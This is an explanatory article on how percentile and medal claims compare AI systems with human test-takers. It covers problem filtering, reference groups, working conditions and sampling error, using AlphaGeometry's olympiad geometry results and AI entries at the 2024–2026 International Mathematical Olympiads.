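# Comparing AI with human percentiles and medals on selected problem sets

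## What a percentile or medal claim compares

Developers of AI systems often describe what a system can do by comparing it with people who took the same test. They may report the share of test-takers whom the system beat, or the medal that its score would have earned, or simply that it did as well as an expert. A raw score means little to anyone who has not seen the test, and a comparison with people looks like a way round that. Here are three such claims:

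- GPT-4, a language model, passed a simulated bar exam (the licensing test for American lawyers) "with a score around the top 10% of test takers", according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).
- AlphaGeometry, a theorem-proving program, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems and approached an average gold medallist, according to Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*.
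- Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the company Anthropic, beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

Claims like these travel. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the bar exam figure widely, according to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*.

A percentile or medal claim depends on which problems count, which people the system is compared with, what conditions each side worked under, and what rule converts the answers into a result. Changing any of these choices can change the result for the same system.

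### The four choices

The coding claim shows all four. According to EconoTimes, the study's tasks were programming jobs whose output a computer could score, which excluded research that needs physical experiments, fresh data or human judges. Each task had one expert solution for comparison. Each AI system started from a working program, had up to 12 hours and some development data to improve it, and ran once. It won if its final code scored higher than the expert's on hidden test cases. Claude's 86 wins would fall to 72 if a win required a margin of more than five points. Both numbers are correct, but neither is a percentage of experts beaten, since a second expert might have written a better or worse solution.

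People who run a comparison often drop some of the original problems because of format, topic, difficulty or suspected leakage, or because the system cannot accept them. Coverage is the share of the original problems that remain in this filtered subset. The full-set score counts all the original problems and treats any that the system could not attempt as failures. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives both figures for the first AlphaGeometry on the geometry problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2000 to 2024. Its formal language could express 66% of the problems, and it solved 54% of the full set, which works out at about 82% of those it could express.

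The reference group is the set of people whose scores define a percentile, such as all test-takers, first-time test-takers or medalists. A score's percentile rank is the percentage of that group who scored lower, so it is meaningless without a named group. "Human baseline" is a broader term for any measured or estimated human performance used for comparison.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage whom an AI system outperforms. That seems reasonable for general abilities such as memory or attention, but it is a low standard for a profession. Fewer than one adult in a hundred practises law, so a system could outperform 99% of adults on a law exam and still score below the average lawyer. Burnell and colleagues call for further scrutiny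 before anyone draws conclusions from a 99th-percentile result, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

Much of the existing work uses narrower groups. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI researchers for often comparing their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. It also cites a review of human baselines that found small samples, missing error estimates, and people and models answering different sets of questions.

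A medal also ranks a system within a reference group, though the group is less obvious. The medal threshold is the lowest score that earned a medal in a particular contest, so it depends on that contest's entrants and problems. At the IMO, each country enters up to six school students, already selected through national competitions.

Working conditions include the time budget (how long a person or system may work on a task), the attempt budget (how many solutions either may generate or submit before one counts) and any help given. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that experts translated five of the six 2024 IMO problems by hand into Lean, a formal proof language, before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof began work on them. Burnell and colleagues want both sides to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They also want unpublished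 test questions, to guard against contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data.

### A test with ten problems

Suppose a test has six problems of type A and four of type B. A program solves every A problem and no B problems, while a person solves 70% of each type on average. The person leads by 7 to 6 on the whole test, but the program leads by 6 to 4.2 if only the type A problems are counted, even though neither one's ability has changed.

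Suppose a program solves every type A problem and no type B problems, while a person solves 70% of each type. Which one scores higher depends on the mix of problems. The program leads if more than 70% of the test is type A, and the two tie at exactly 70%.

Percentiles change even more. Suppose the program is compared with a crowd instead of one person. The crowd's success rates are spread evenly from 40% to 100%, and each member is equally good at both types of problem. Ignoring luck on the day, the program's score of 60% on the full set puts it above a third of the crowd, while its score of 100% on type A alone puts it above almost everyone. If the reference group includes only people who solve at least 60%, perhaps because that is the pass mark, the program's percentile rank on the full set drops from 33 to zero.

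Another easy mistake is to take the program's score from the subset and the human score from the whole test. Suppose people solve 90% of type A problems and 40% of type B, for an average of 7 out of 10 on the whole test. The program's 100% on type A then seems to be 30 points above the human score of 70%. But people average 90% on those same six problems, so the program's real lead is 10 points.

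### What 6, 30 or 300 problems can show

Even when everyone agrees on the four choices, a score on a handful of problems is a noisy measure of ability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that could have appeared. Let $p$ be the share of that population that the system would solve. Each question then behaves like a biased coin, worth 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, with variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true $p$:

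$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Because $p$ is unknown, analysts substitute the observed score and take 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% interval. The table shows this interval for a score of five in six on sets of three sizes. AI systems have achieved this score in practice. AlphaGeometry scored 25 of 30, and *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems.

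| Result | Standard error | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 15 points | 54% to 113% | 44% to 97% |
| 25 of 30 | 7 points | 70% to 97% | 66% to 93% |
| 250 of 300 | 2 points | 79% to 88% | 79% to 87% |

A six-problem test is too short to distinguish a solver who succeeds about half the time from one who almost never fails. With 30 problems, a ten-point gap between a system and the human average could still be due to chance, but with 300, even a five-point gap starts to be evidence of a real difference. Using ten times as many problems reduces the sampling error only to about a third.

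The simple interval is unreliable on small tests, which is why it can include an impossible success rate of 113%. It relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages roughly normal when $n$ is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates and checked how often the intervals contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's interval, which includes every $p$ for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of $p$.

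The simple formula for the standard error doesn't work for a perfect score. With $p = 1$ it gives zero, as if the system could never fail. Chen reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 on that year's IMO, which means it solved all six problems. A solver with true success rate $p$ gets all $n$ problems right with probability $p^n$, and $p^6$ equals 0.05 when $p$ is about 0.61. So a solver that succeeds on only 61% of such problems would still get all six right about one time in twenty. The success rate that gives the same chance of a perfect score is about 90% for 30 problems and 99% for 300.

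The difficulty of the problems also limits the comparison. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability, because it does not show how much harder the problems could have been before the system failed, and it ties the system with everyone else who got full marks, however much their abilities differ.

Sampling error matters when a claim goes beyond the contest a system took. It has no bearing on whether the system's score passed that contest's medal threshold, but it does affect a claim that the system performs at "gold-medal level", which also covers next year's problems. The standard error formula is only a rough guide here, because contest problems are not a random draw (the IMO's six are spread over algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory). The formula is even less reliable when questions are related. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found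 that the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for the grouping.

People and systems usually face the same problems. Miller recommends comparing their results question by question, because the luck of getting an easy or hard set of problems then affects both scores and partly cancels out. But it cancels only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both. In the ten-problem example, the program fails on type B and the person fails equally often on both types, so pairing their results doesn't help. Pairing probably helps less when comparing AI systems with people than when comparing two similar models.

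### Fair and unfair filtering

Dropping problems is often right. A claim about geometry should leave out algebra problems, and Trinh and colleagues limit their conclusion to "proving Euclidean plane geometry theorems". A question with a wrong answer key measures nothing useful, and a leaked question may measure memory. Removing either kind improves the evidence if the problems are chosen without looking at which ones the system failed, and if the people are rescored on the remaining problems. The full-set score is then the worse measure, because it gives the system credit for leaked answers and marks it down for the examiners' mistakes.

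Filtering by what the system can handle is different, because it drops the problems that the system is expected to fail. Suppose that the type B problems in the ten-problem test contain diagrams and the program reads only text. Dropping them removes four certain failures and raises the score from 60% to 100%. The new score supports a claim about text problems, but not about the whole test, let alone the profession that the test serves. Reporting the coverage and the full-set score beside the filtered score would show readers the difference and take almost no effort.

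In practice, a filter can remove sound questions as well as faulty ones. Romero and colleagues, who build difficulty scales from human test results, exclude questions with ambiguous answer keys and questions that need visual material. An ambiguous key is a fault in the question, but needing a picture is not, so the second exclusion limits the scales to text questions. Romero and colleagues make this limit clear by calling their items text-only.

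The 100 coding tasks fall somewhere in between. The organisers kept only tasks that a computer could score because of how they graded, not because of what the systems could do. But an AI agent can likely check its own work on such tasks during its 12 hours, so the filter may still favour the systems. The remaining tasks can fairly be called "scientific coding tasks" but not "scientific research".

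### The claims in a policy document

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written for policymakers, words its medal claims in several ways. The list of key developments includes "gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions". The chapter on capabilities is more exact: in July 2025 two companies' models reached gold-level scores, "solving five out of six problems under competition-like conditions". The loosest version, in the same chapter, is that leading systems "perform at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions". This version presents a result on six problems from one contest as a general property of AI systems and omits the qualification about conditions.

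Bengio and colleagues make a broader claim about experts, writing that general-purpose AI systems "now perform at or above the level of human experts ...". They support this with scores of over 90% on undergraduate-level exams and over 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Comparing these scores with expert performance requires the experts' own scores. For the hardest part of GPQA, Romero and colleagues give about 70% for experts answering in their own field and 85% to 88% for the best models, so the claim holds for those questions and those experts.

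Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results often overstate practical usefulness, and they note that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination. But a reader who quotes one sentence on its own omits these warnings, and some of the sentences are important. In the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, they write that OpenAI's o3 model can "outperform 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols", and shortly afterwards that such capabilities have led some experts to think weapons development has become somewhat easier. How worried a government should be depends partly on how many experts took part and what they could look up while they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state the number of human participants, the resources they had, and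 any important difference between their test and the AI system's.

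## AlphaGeometry and the thirty geometry problems

AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine derives everything that follows from the facts in a geometry problem by fixed rules about angles, lengths, ratios and circles. If the target statement isn't among the results, the language model adds an auxiliary point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine runs again on the larger diagram. This repeats until the engine derives the target or the program runs out of attempts.

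AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the IMO, just behind the average gold medalist. About a year later, some of the researchers behind it published its score on a longer list of IMO geometry problems. The same program had solved 27 of 50, slightly fewer than the average bronze medalist.

### How the team chose the problems

AlphaGeometry cannot process English, so someone first has to rewrite each problem in a formal language. The language has nine kinds of basic statement, for example that two segments are equal, two lines are parallel, or four points lie on one circle. It defines each point as the intersection of at most two lines or circles. It can express many standard olympiad diagrams, but not inequalities, moving points, sums of lengths, or questions that ask for the size of an angle.

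For *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh and colleagues took the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2022 that could be expressed in AlphaGeometry's language and translated them by hand. They named the resulting set of 30 problems IMO-AG-30. By their count, it covers 75% of the "non-combinatorial" geometry problems, which implies a pool of about 40. (Combinatorial geometry is about arrangements of many points or lines.) The longer list has 47 entries for the same years, and the set covers only 64% of them. The 75% figure seems to be higher mainly because it excludes combinatorial geometry.

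A translated problem can also differ from the original. In the first problem of 2004, contestants had to prove that a certain point lies between two corners of a triangle. AlphaGeometry proved only that the point lies somewhere on the line through those corners, a difference that Trinh and colleagues point out.

### How the team built the medalist averages

An IMO contestant gets between 0 and 7 marks for each problem, while the program either proves the theorem or fails. To put both on one scale, Trinh and colleagues divided the human marks by seven, so that a contestant with 4 marks counts as having solved 0.57 of a problem. The average for a group of medalists is then presumably

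$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{30} \frac{\bar{m}_i}{7}$$

where $\bar{m}_i$ is the mean mark on problem $i$ among the people who won that medal in that problem's year. This gives 25.9 for gold medalists, 22.9 for silver and 19.3 for bronze. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, add that the average over all contestants is 15.2. These are composite figures, since nobody competes in every olympiad for 23 years.

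The rescaling puts the program at a slight disadvantage because only the human contestants get partial credit. If every gold medalist got 4 of the 7 marks on a problem, the group would be credited with 0.57 of a solution although no one had solved it. Counting only complete solutions would lower the human averages, though the size of the drop can't be calculated from the published figures.

Medals also depend on the total over six problems from all four topics, so a gold medalist is a good all-rounder and not necessarily a strong geometer. In 2024 the gold threshold was 29 marks out of 42 (Google DeepMind, 2024), so a contestant could have scored zero on the geometry problem and still won gold with six marks to spare. A reference group of the best geometers at each olympiad would presumably have a higher average than 25.9. But geometry marks count towards the medal, so contestants who had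 a lucky day in geometry are somewhat over-represented among the medalists.

Working conditions differed too. Contestants have 4.5 hours for three problems and no calculator. AlphaGeometry used four graphics processors for each problem and a pool of 10,000 ordinary processors for all thirty. This computing advantage probably doesn't explain the whole score, because the program still solved 21 problems with less than 2% of its search budget.

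Trinh and colleagues make another medal claim, about 2000 and 2015. The program solved both geometry problems in each year, and a coach of the USA's IMO team recommended full marks for its solutions. Full marks on two problems would give 14 out of 42, enough for a medal in those years even with no marks on the other four problems. However, these are two contests out of 23, picked because the program had solved all their geometry problems.

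### Adding the other problems

The longer list comes from Chervonyi and colleagues, who introduced the successor program AlphaGeometry2. They counted 45 geometry problems at the IMO from 2000 to 2024 and split five of them into two parts to suit their formal language, which makes 50 items. They call this set IMO-AG-50, and they report the first AlphaGeometry and the medalist averages on both sets. Subtracting one from the other gives the results on the 20 items that the original set lacked:

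| | Original 30 | Added 20 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (83%) | 2 (10%) | 27 (54%) |
| Average gold medalist | 25.9 (86%) | 15.0 (75%) | 40.9 (82%) |
| Average silver medalist | 22.9 (76%) | 11.0 (55%) | 33.9 (68%) |
| Average bronze medalist | 19.3 (64%) | 7.8 (39%) | 27.1 (54%) |

The program solved 5.7 more of the original thirty problems than the average bronze medalist but 5.8 fewer of the twenty added ones, so the two were nearly even across all 50. It failed on 18 of the added problems, and it could not attempt 17 of those because its language could express only 33 of the 50 problems.

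Only three of the twenty problems come from 2023 and 2024. The other 17 were already part of the olympiad's record when the team assembled the first set, so newer problems explain little of the reversal.

The omitted items were also harder for people. Gold medalists' success rate falls from 86% on the original items to 75% on the added ones, and bronze medalists' rate falls from 64% to 39%. This may be partly because the kinds of problem that the language excludes tend to be harder. Even AlphaGeometry2 cannot express six of the fifty problems, and four of these six were the third or sixth problem of their olympiad, which are usually the hardest.

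The added problems were harder, but a rough comparison with human contestants indicates that difficulty accounts for only a small part of the program's drop in performance. Its score of 25 on the original set is 70% of the way from the silver average to the gold average. The same position on the added problems would be about 13.8 out of 20, and the program solved two. The language accounts for most of the remaining drop.

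Trinh and colleagues concluded that AlphaGeometry was the first program to surpass the average IMO contestant at proving theorems in plane geometry, and this claim still holds on the longer list. The average contestant scored 15.2 on the original problems and would need another 11.8 on the added ones to match the program's total of 27, but even silver medalists scored only 11.0 on those. The comparison with gold medalists was much less robust.

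The medal comparison was fragile even on the original thirty problems. If they are a sample of the olympiad problems that fit the program's language, its score of 25 has a standard error of about two problems. That is too large to tell whether the program's underlying level was nearer to silver (2.1 problems below its score) or gold (0.9 above). On all fifty problems, the program scored 13.9 below the gold average, a gap of about four standard errors that is very unlikely to be due to luck.

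DeepMind's researchers deserve credit for disclosing the limits of the comparison. They stated the 75% coverage and said they had excluded inequalities and combinatorial geometry. They also called the human figures "only an approximate comparison", noting that people work from ordinary language and that the real contest covers other subjects. DeepMind also published the 27 out of 50 result. The abstract of the first paper is less careful, since it refers to "30 latest olympiad-level problems" without mentioning that the team chose problems by what the program could accept. Scientific American's headline, *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians*, omitted the qualifications.

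### What weaker methods score on the thirty

AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30 is described as close to gold-medal level. Its symbolic engine alone, without the language model, solves 14, so nearly half the problems need no auxiliary points. Adding human-written rules for choosing such points raises the score to 18, the highest of the baselines in the first paper.

Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. It does not imitate human proofs. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved ten of the thirty problems with up to 48 hours for each. Sinha and colleagues reran it on a laptop with a five-minute limit, and it solved 15 problems, including 14 within five seconds. Their software could not represent four of the thirty, and they counted those as failures.

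Two of those 15 were among the five that AlphaGeometry had missed. Running both methods and accepting a proof from either therefore solves 27, and Sinha and colleagues presented this as the first AI method to outperform an IMO gold medalist. The claim is correct for the thirty problems, but Chervonyi and colleagues object in a footnote that it covers only a subset of IMO geometry. On all fifty items, the combination is certain to solve only 29, and it would need 12 of the remaining 21 to pass the gold medalists' average.

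In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with a program that added auxiliary points at random, ran a symbolic engine, and tried again if that failed. It solved 25 of the thirty problems, the same number as AlphaGeometry. Their full system, HAGeo, prioritizes points with notable geometric properties, such as lying where three lines meet, and solves 28 without any neural network.

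This result shows that a fast symbolic engine and a few thousand random guesses can reach a near-gold score on this set without much insight into where to put a point. It doesn't prove that AlphaGeometry's language model was useless, because Duan and colleagues ran their random search on a rebuilt engine, which is about 20 times faster than the original and can handle two names for the same point. With the original engine, the language model raised the score from 14 to 25.

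Duan and colleagues also checked the published proofs and found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 is wrong. In the first problem of 2020, the ninth step relies on three points being on one line, which the program never proved. That reduces its score to 24 on the original set and, by the same correction, to 26 on all fifty. The proof had passed the program's own checks, which shows that automatic scoring can miss errors. The USA team coach could not have caught this one, having reviewed only the solutions from 2000 and 2015.

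Later systems have used up the set completely. AlphaGeometry2 solves all thirty, and so does TongGeometry, a program that combines language models with a guided search. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026) describes TongGeometry as outperforming average top human competitors "on this specific dataset", which is about as much as anyone can claim from these problems. Here are the main results in order, with the human averages among them:

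| Solver | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, first test | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method, second test | 15 |
| *Average contestant* | *15.2* |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written rules | 18 |
| *Average bronze medalist* | *19.3* |
| Wu's method with the symbolic engine | 21 |
| *Average silver medalist* | *22.9* |
| AlphaGeometry | 25, or 24 without the faulty proof |
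| Random auxiliary points | 25 |
| *Average gold medalist* | *25.9* |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |
| HAGeo | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry | 30 |

This is partly because the set is fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues used difficulty ratings from users of ShuZhiMi, a Chinese platform for olympiad problems, on a scale from 1 to 7. The thirty problems average 2.85. They then built a set of 409 problems, HAGeo-409, with an average rating of 3.47. AlphaGeometry solved 43% of these, random points 50% and HAGeo 64%, with a similar number of attempts.

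The results fall steeply as the problems get harder, which the averages don't show. AlphaGeometry solved 73% of the problems rated below 3, but 5% of those rated from 5 to 6 and none of the 22 rated higher. Duan and colleagues gave each method a 64-core machine and 1.5 hours, so AlphaGeometry's search was much narrower than in DeepMind's own test. It would probably score above 43% with the full computing resources.

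AlphaGeometry did best on an older set of 231 textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and well-known theorems, solving 98.7% of them. Its scores on olympiad-style geometry have therefore been 99%, 83%, 54% and 43%, depending on who assembled the problems and, for the 43% score, how long it could search.

### AlphaGeometry2 and the full set

Chervonyi and colleagues extended the formal language to cover moving points, questions that ask for an angle or a ratio, sums of lengths, and points that have to satisfy three or more conditions at once. The language can now express 44 of the fifty problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the fifty, counting the six that the language can't express as failures. This is above the gold medalists' average of 40.9.

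That makes it a much better claim than the original one. The program and the medalists are scored on the same list, and any gap in the language lowers the program's score. But the lead is only 1.1 problems, and the standard error of 42 out of 50 is 2.6 problems, so the lead is well within sampling error if the claim is about olympiad geometry in general.

Counting each split problem once could shrink the lead further. AlphaGeometry2 solved both halves of all five, so its score would become 37 out of 45. If the human averages also count the split problems twice, the gold medalists' score would fall by five points if they were perfect on these problems, and by less otherwise. Gold medalists would overtake the program if they averaged below 78% on the five. That seems unlikely, since none was a third or sixth problem, but even a 90% average would leave the program only 0.6 points ahead.

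The result also depends on computing power. AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches in parallel and lets them share the facts they find. With a single search it solved 38, which is between the silver and gold averages. DeepMind has not released the code for the full search because it relies on the company's internal infrastructure, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test that produced 42.

InternGeometry, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has since done slightly better. It is a language model that proposes points and intermediate claims, sends them to a symbolic engine and adjusts its plan based on the results. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, report that it solved 44 of the fifty. It could make up to 256 attempts at each problem, with up to 200 steps per attempt. Contestants hand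 in only one solution, but the program's extra attempts are more like extra thinking time than extra submissions, because the engine checks every proof and the program can recognise a successful attempt without a grader.

The results for individual problems are more informative than InternGeometry's two-problem lead over AlphaGeometry2. InternGeometry solved every problem that AlphaGeometry2 had solved, plus the two that AlphaGeometry2 had attempted without success. The six it missed are the same six that AlphaGeometry2's language cannot express. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the limited range of geometric engines. Systems of this kind have solved nearly all the problems on the list that they can handle, and the remaining problems are those that the first filter removed.

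Scoring a system on all fifty problems does not remove the risks of testing on old ones. Chervonyi and colleagues used the success rate on past IMO problems as their main measure during development and compared search settings by how many of the fifty each one solved. They also knew which kinds of statement the old language had failed to express. All of this fits the system to the test, although it does not put solutions into the training data, which the team generated from random diagrams. InternGeometry has a further risk of contamination because it starts from a general language model that may well have been trained on solutions to famous olympiad problems.

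Results on newer problems are somewhat reassuring, though they cover only one problem a year. AlphaGeometry2 proved the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad within 30 seconds, as part of DeepMind's silver-level result that year. HAGeo solved the 2024 and 2025 problems in under 20 seconds each, and InternGeometry also solved the 2025 problem.

Chervonyi and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry2 on 30 problems from the IMO's shortlists, the candidate problems from which each year's contest is chosen. They picked from the hardest problems that had never appeared at an olympiad and could be expressed in the system's new language. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20. No contestants' marks exist for these problems, so the score can't be matched to a medal.

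### Who translates the problem?

The medalists read the problems themselves, while AlphaGeometry2 scored 42 on problems that people had largely prepared for it. This difference is substantial because rewriting a problem formally can take a good deal of mathematical judgement. In the preprint of their paper, Chervonyi and colleagues tried using Gemini, Google's general language model, to do the rewriting, and it translated 33 of the 44 expressible problems correctly. Even if AlphaGeometry2 had proved all 33, its score with automatic translation would have been just below the silver medalists' average of 33.9.

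Translation has improved since then, but it is still a weak point. In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 43 past IMO problems in a compact geometry language, and a rule-based program then converted the result into Lean, the general proof language. Their system proved 29 of the resulting statements and found counterexamples to the other 14, which showed that those were false as written. After experts corrected them, the system proved them all. It also translated and proved the geometry problem from the 2026 olympiad without correction.

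Its score is 29 out of 43 with automatic translation alone, and 43 out of 43 if experts may correct the translation. Most of the errors were missing conditions that a human reader takes for granted. In one problem from 2007, the automatic translation allowed a "parallelogram" whose four corners lie on a single line, and the theorem fails for that shape.

Human checking has the same weakness. Three experts reviewed 200 machine-written statements from Shen and colleagues' wider test and judged 157 of them faithful to the original problems. The system then found counterexamples to 22 of those 157.

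## AI medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

AlphaGeometry's medal comparison combined problems from 23 olympiads, and its developers left out those the system could not represent. A new International Mathematical Olympiad avoids both difficulties. Every July it provides six problems that were not in any model's training data, and several hundred students attempt the same six. All six count towards an AI system's score out of 42. Most arguments about these results therefore concern the conditions under which the systems worked and how much can be concluded from six problems.

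Contestants write full proofs in two 4.5-hour sessions, and the jury then sets that year's medal thresholds. About half of the contestants receive a medal and about 8% receive gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Scores are whole numbers and the contest has no tie-breaker, so the jury can only approximate these shares. *IMO medal boundaries*, an analysis of past decisions, mentions long debates about where to set the thresholds and a 2015 proposal to break ties.

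The main AI results of the three years came from quite different conditions:

| Entry | Score | Gold threshold | Working time | Problem statements | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 28 | 29 | Up to three days | Translated by experts | Two mathematicians, using IMO rules |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 | 35 | 4.5-hour sessions | Official text | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | 35 | 4.5-hour sessions | Official text | Three former medalists |
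| Huawei and RedNote, 2026 | 42 each | 29 | Limit set by the organizers | Official text | IMO organizers |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 30 | 29 | 4.5-hour sessions | Official text | IMO graders |

### 2024: one mark short of gold

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the learning method behind Google DeepMind's chess and Go programs. It writes its proofs in Lean, so a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a second language model translated about a million problems into formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. AlphaProof then trained on each proof that passed the check so that it could solve harder problems.

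At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. One of the problems AlphaProof solved was the hardest of the contest, which only five students solved. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. The four complete solutions earned 28 marks, one mark below the threshold for a gold medal.

The missing mark may be partly due to AlphaProof's method. Students often get a mark or two for progress on a problem they can't finish. A Lean proof either passes or fails, so AlphaProof had little chance of partial marks in combinatorics.

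In other ways the conditions favored the programs. Experts translated the problems for them, and they had far more time than the students. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, so under the students' time limit the score might have been as low as 7 points. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, generating variations of each problem and learning from its proofs of them until it could solve the original.

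The marking is harder to fault, because Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, scored the solutions by the contest's own rules. Google DeepMind disclosed the translation and the extra days in its announcement. The company also tried a second system, a language model that worked in ordinary English, on the same six problems, but it gave no score and said only that the results "showed great promise".

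### 2025: two scores of 35

A year later, Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's language model, read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in English within the 4.5-hour limit, so Google DeepMind no longer needed the translators or the extra days. It solved five problems for 35 marks. IMO coordinators graded its solutions using the same criteria as for students.

OpenAI reported the same score on the same five problems but did not enter the competition, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes. Its result came from a retrospective contest, in which an AI system replays a finished contest and is scored against the recorded human results. According to OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, read the official problem statements and wrote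 its proofs in natural language. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof.

The ban on internet access matters more when a model attempts the problems after the exam than it would on exam day, because people post solutions online soon afterward. Outsiders have to rely on the company's statement that the model had no access to those solutions.

Google trained Gemini on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI said it had not optimized its model for the olympiad, according to Willison. Students also spend years studying past solutions and collecting tips, but they can't bring written copies into the exam.

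The Google and OpenAI systems each scored 35, which was exactly the gold threshold. Of the 630 contestants, 67 won gold medals, 46 with a score of 35 and 21 with higher scores. One gold for every twelve contestants would have meant about 52, but because of the tie at 35, the jury had to choose between 67 and 21. If it had set the threshold at 36, the two AI systems would have had silver-level scores for the same proofs. Their percentile rank would still have been 89, since 563 students scored below 35.

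### 2026: perfect scores and a narrow gold

In 2026 the organizers evaluated several companies' entries. Most public details of the process come from the entrants. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report, says companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote added that the process prohibited human intervention during the test and that the organizers graded the solutions.

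RedNote and the Chinese electronics company Huawei each reported scoring 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. Huawei's announcement, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), says the IMO invited the company to take part. It quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulating Huawei on "a perfect score of 42 points on the problems" of that year's contest.

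RedNote entered a language model, while Huawei entered an agent, which is a language model with software around it that lets it plan and use tools. Huawei had built this agent for competitions. According to the Chinese technology news report *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), the agent could use programs for algebra and for drawing diagrams. If it used them during the contest, it had help that students don't get.

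The chipmaker Nvidia documented its entry much more fully in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Its system used no tools or internet access and scored 30, with full marks on four problems and one mark on each of the other two.

That was enough for gold, one mark above the threshold of 29. Google DeepMind's programs had also solved four problems in 2024, when the threshold was the same, but received silver because they earned two fewer marks of partial credit.

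Other results from 2026 are unofficial. According to GMA News, Deedy Das, a technology investor, gave the six problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes an open-source system that also solved all six. It worked from formal versions of the problems that Axiom Math had prepared, so its input was closer to AlphaProof's in 2024 than to the students' exam paper.

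### Tao's team leader

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who won IMO gold at thirteen, set out the main objection to such comparisons in online posts in July 2025. He imagined a team leader changing the format for six students. The leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow calculators and search engines. The students might work as a team while the leader steered them away from unpromising ideas. They might each write a solution and let the leader submit only the best one, or the leader might quietly withdraw the team if no solution was good enough.

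The students would still have produced every solution themselves, but a team that would miss bronze under the normal rules might reach gold under some of these. Tao warned against comparing results from formats the competitors chose themselves, and he declined to comment on self-reported scores unless the developer had disclosed its methods before the contest.

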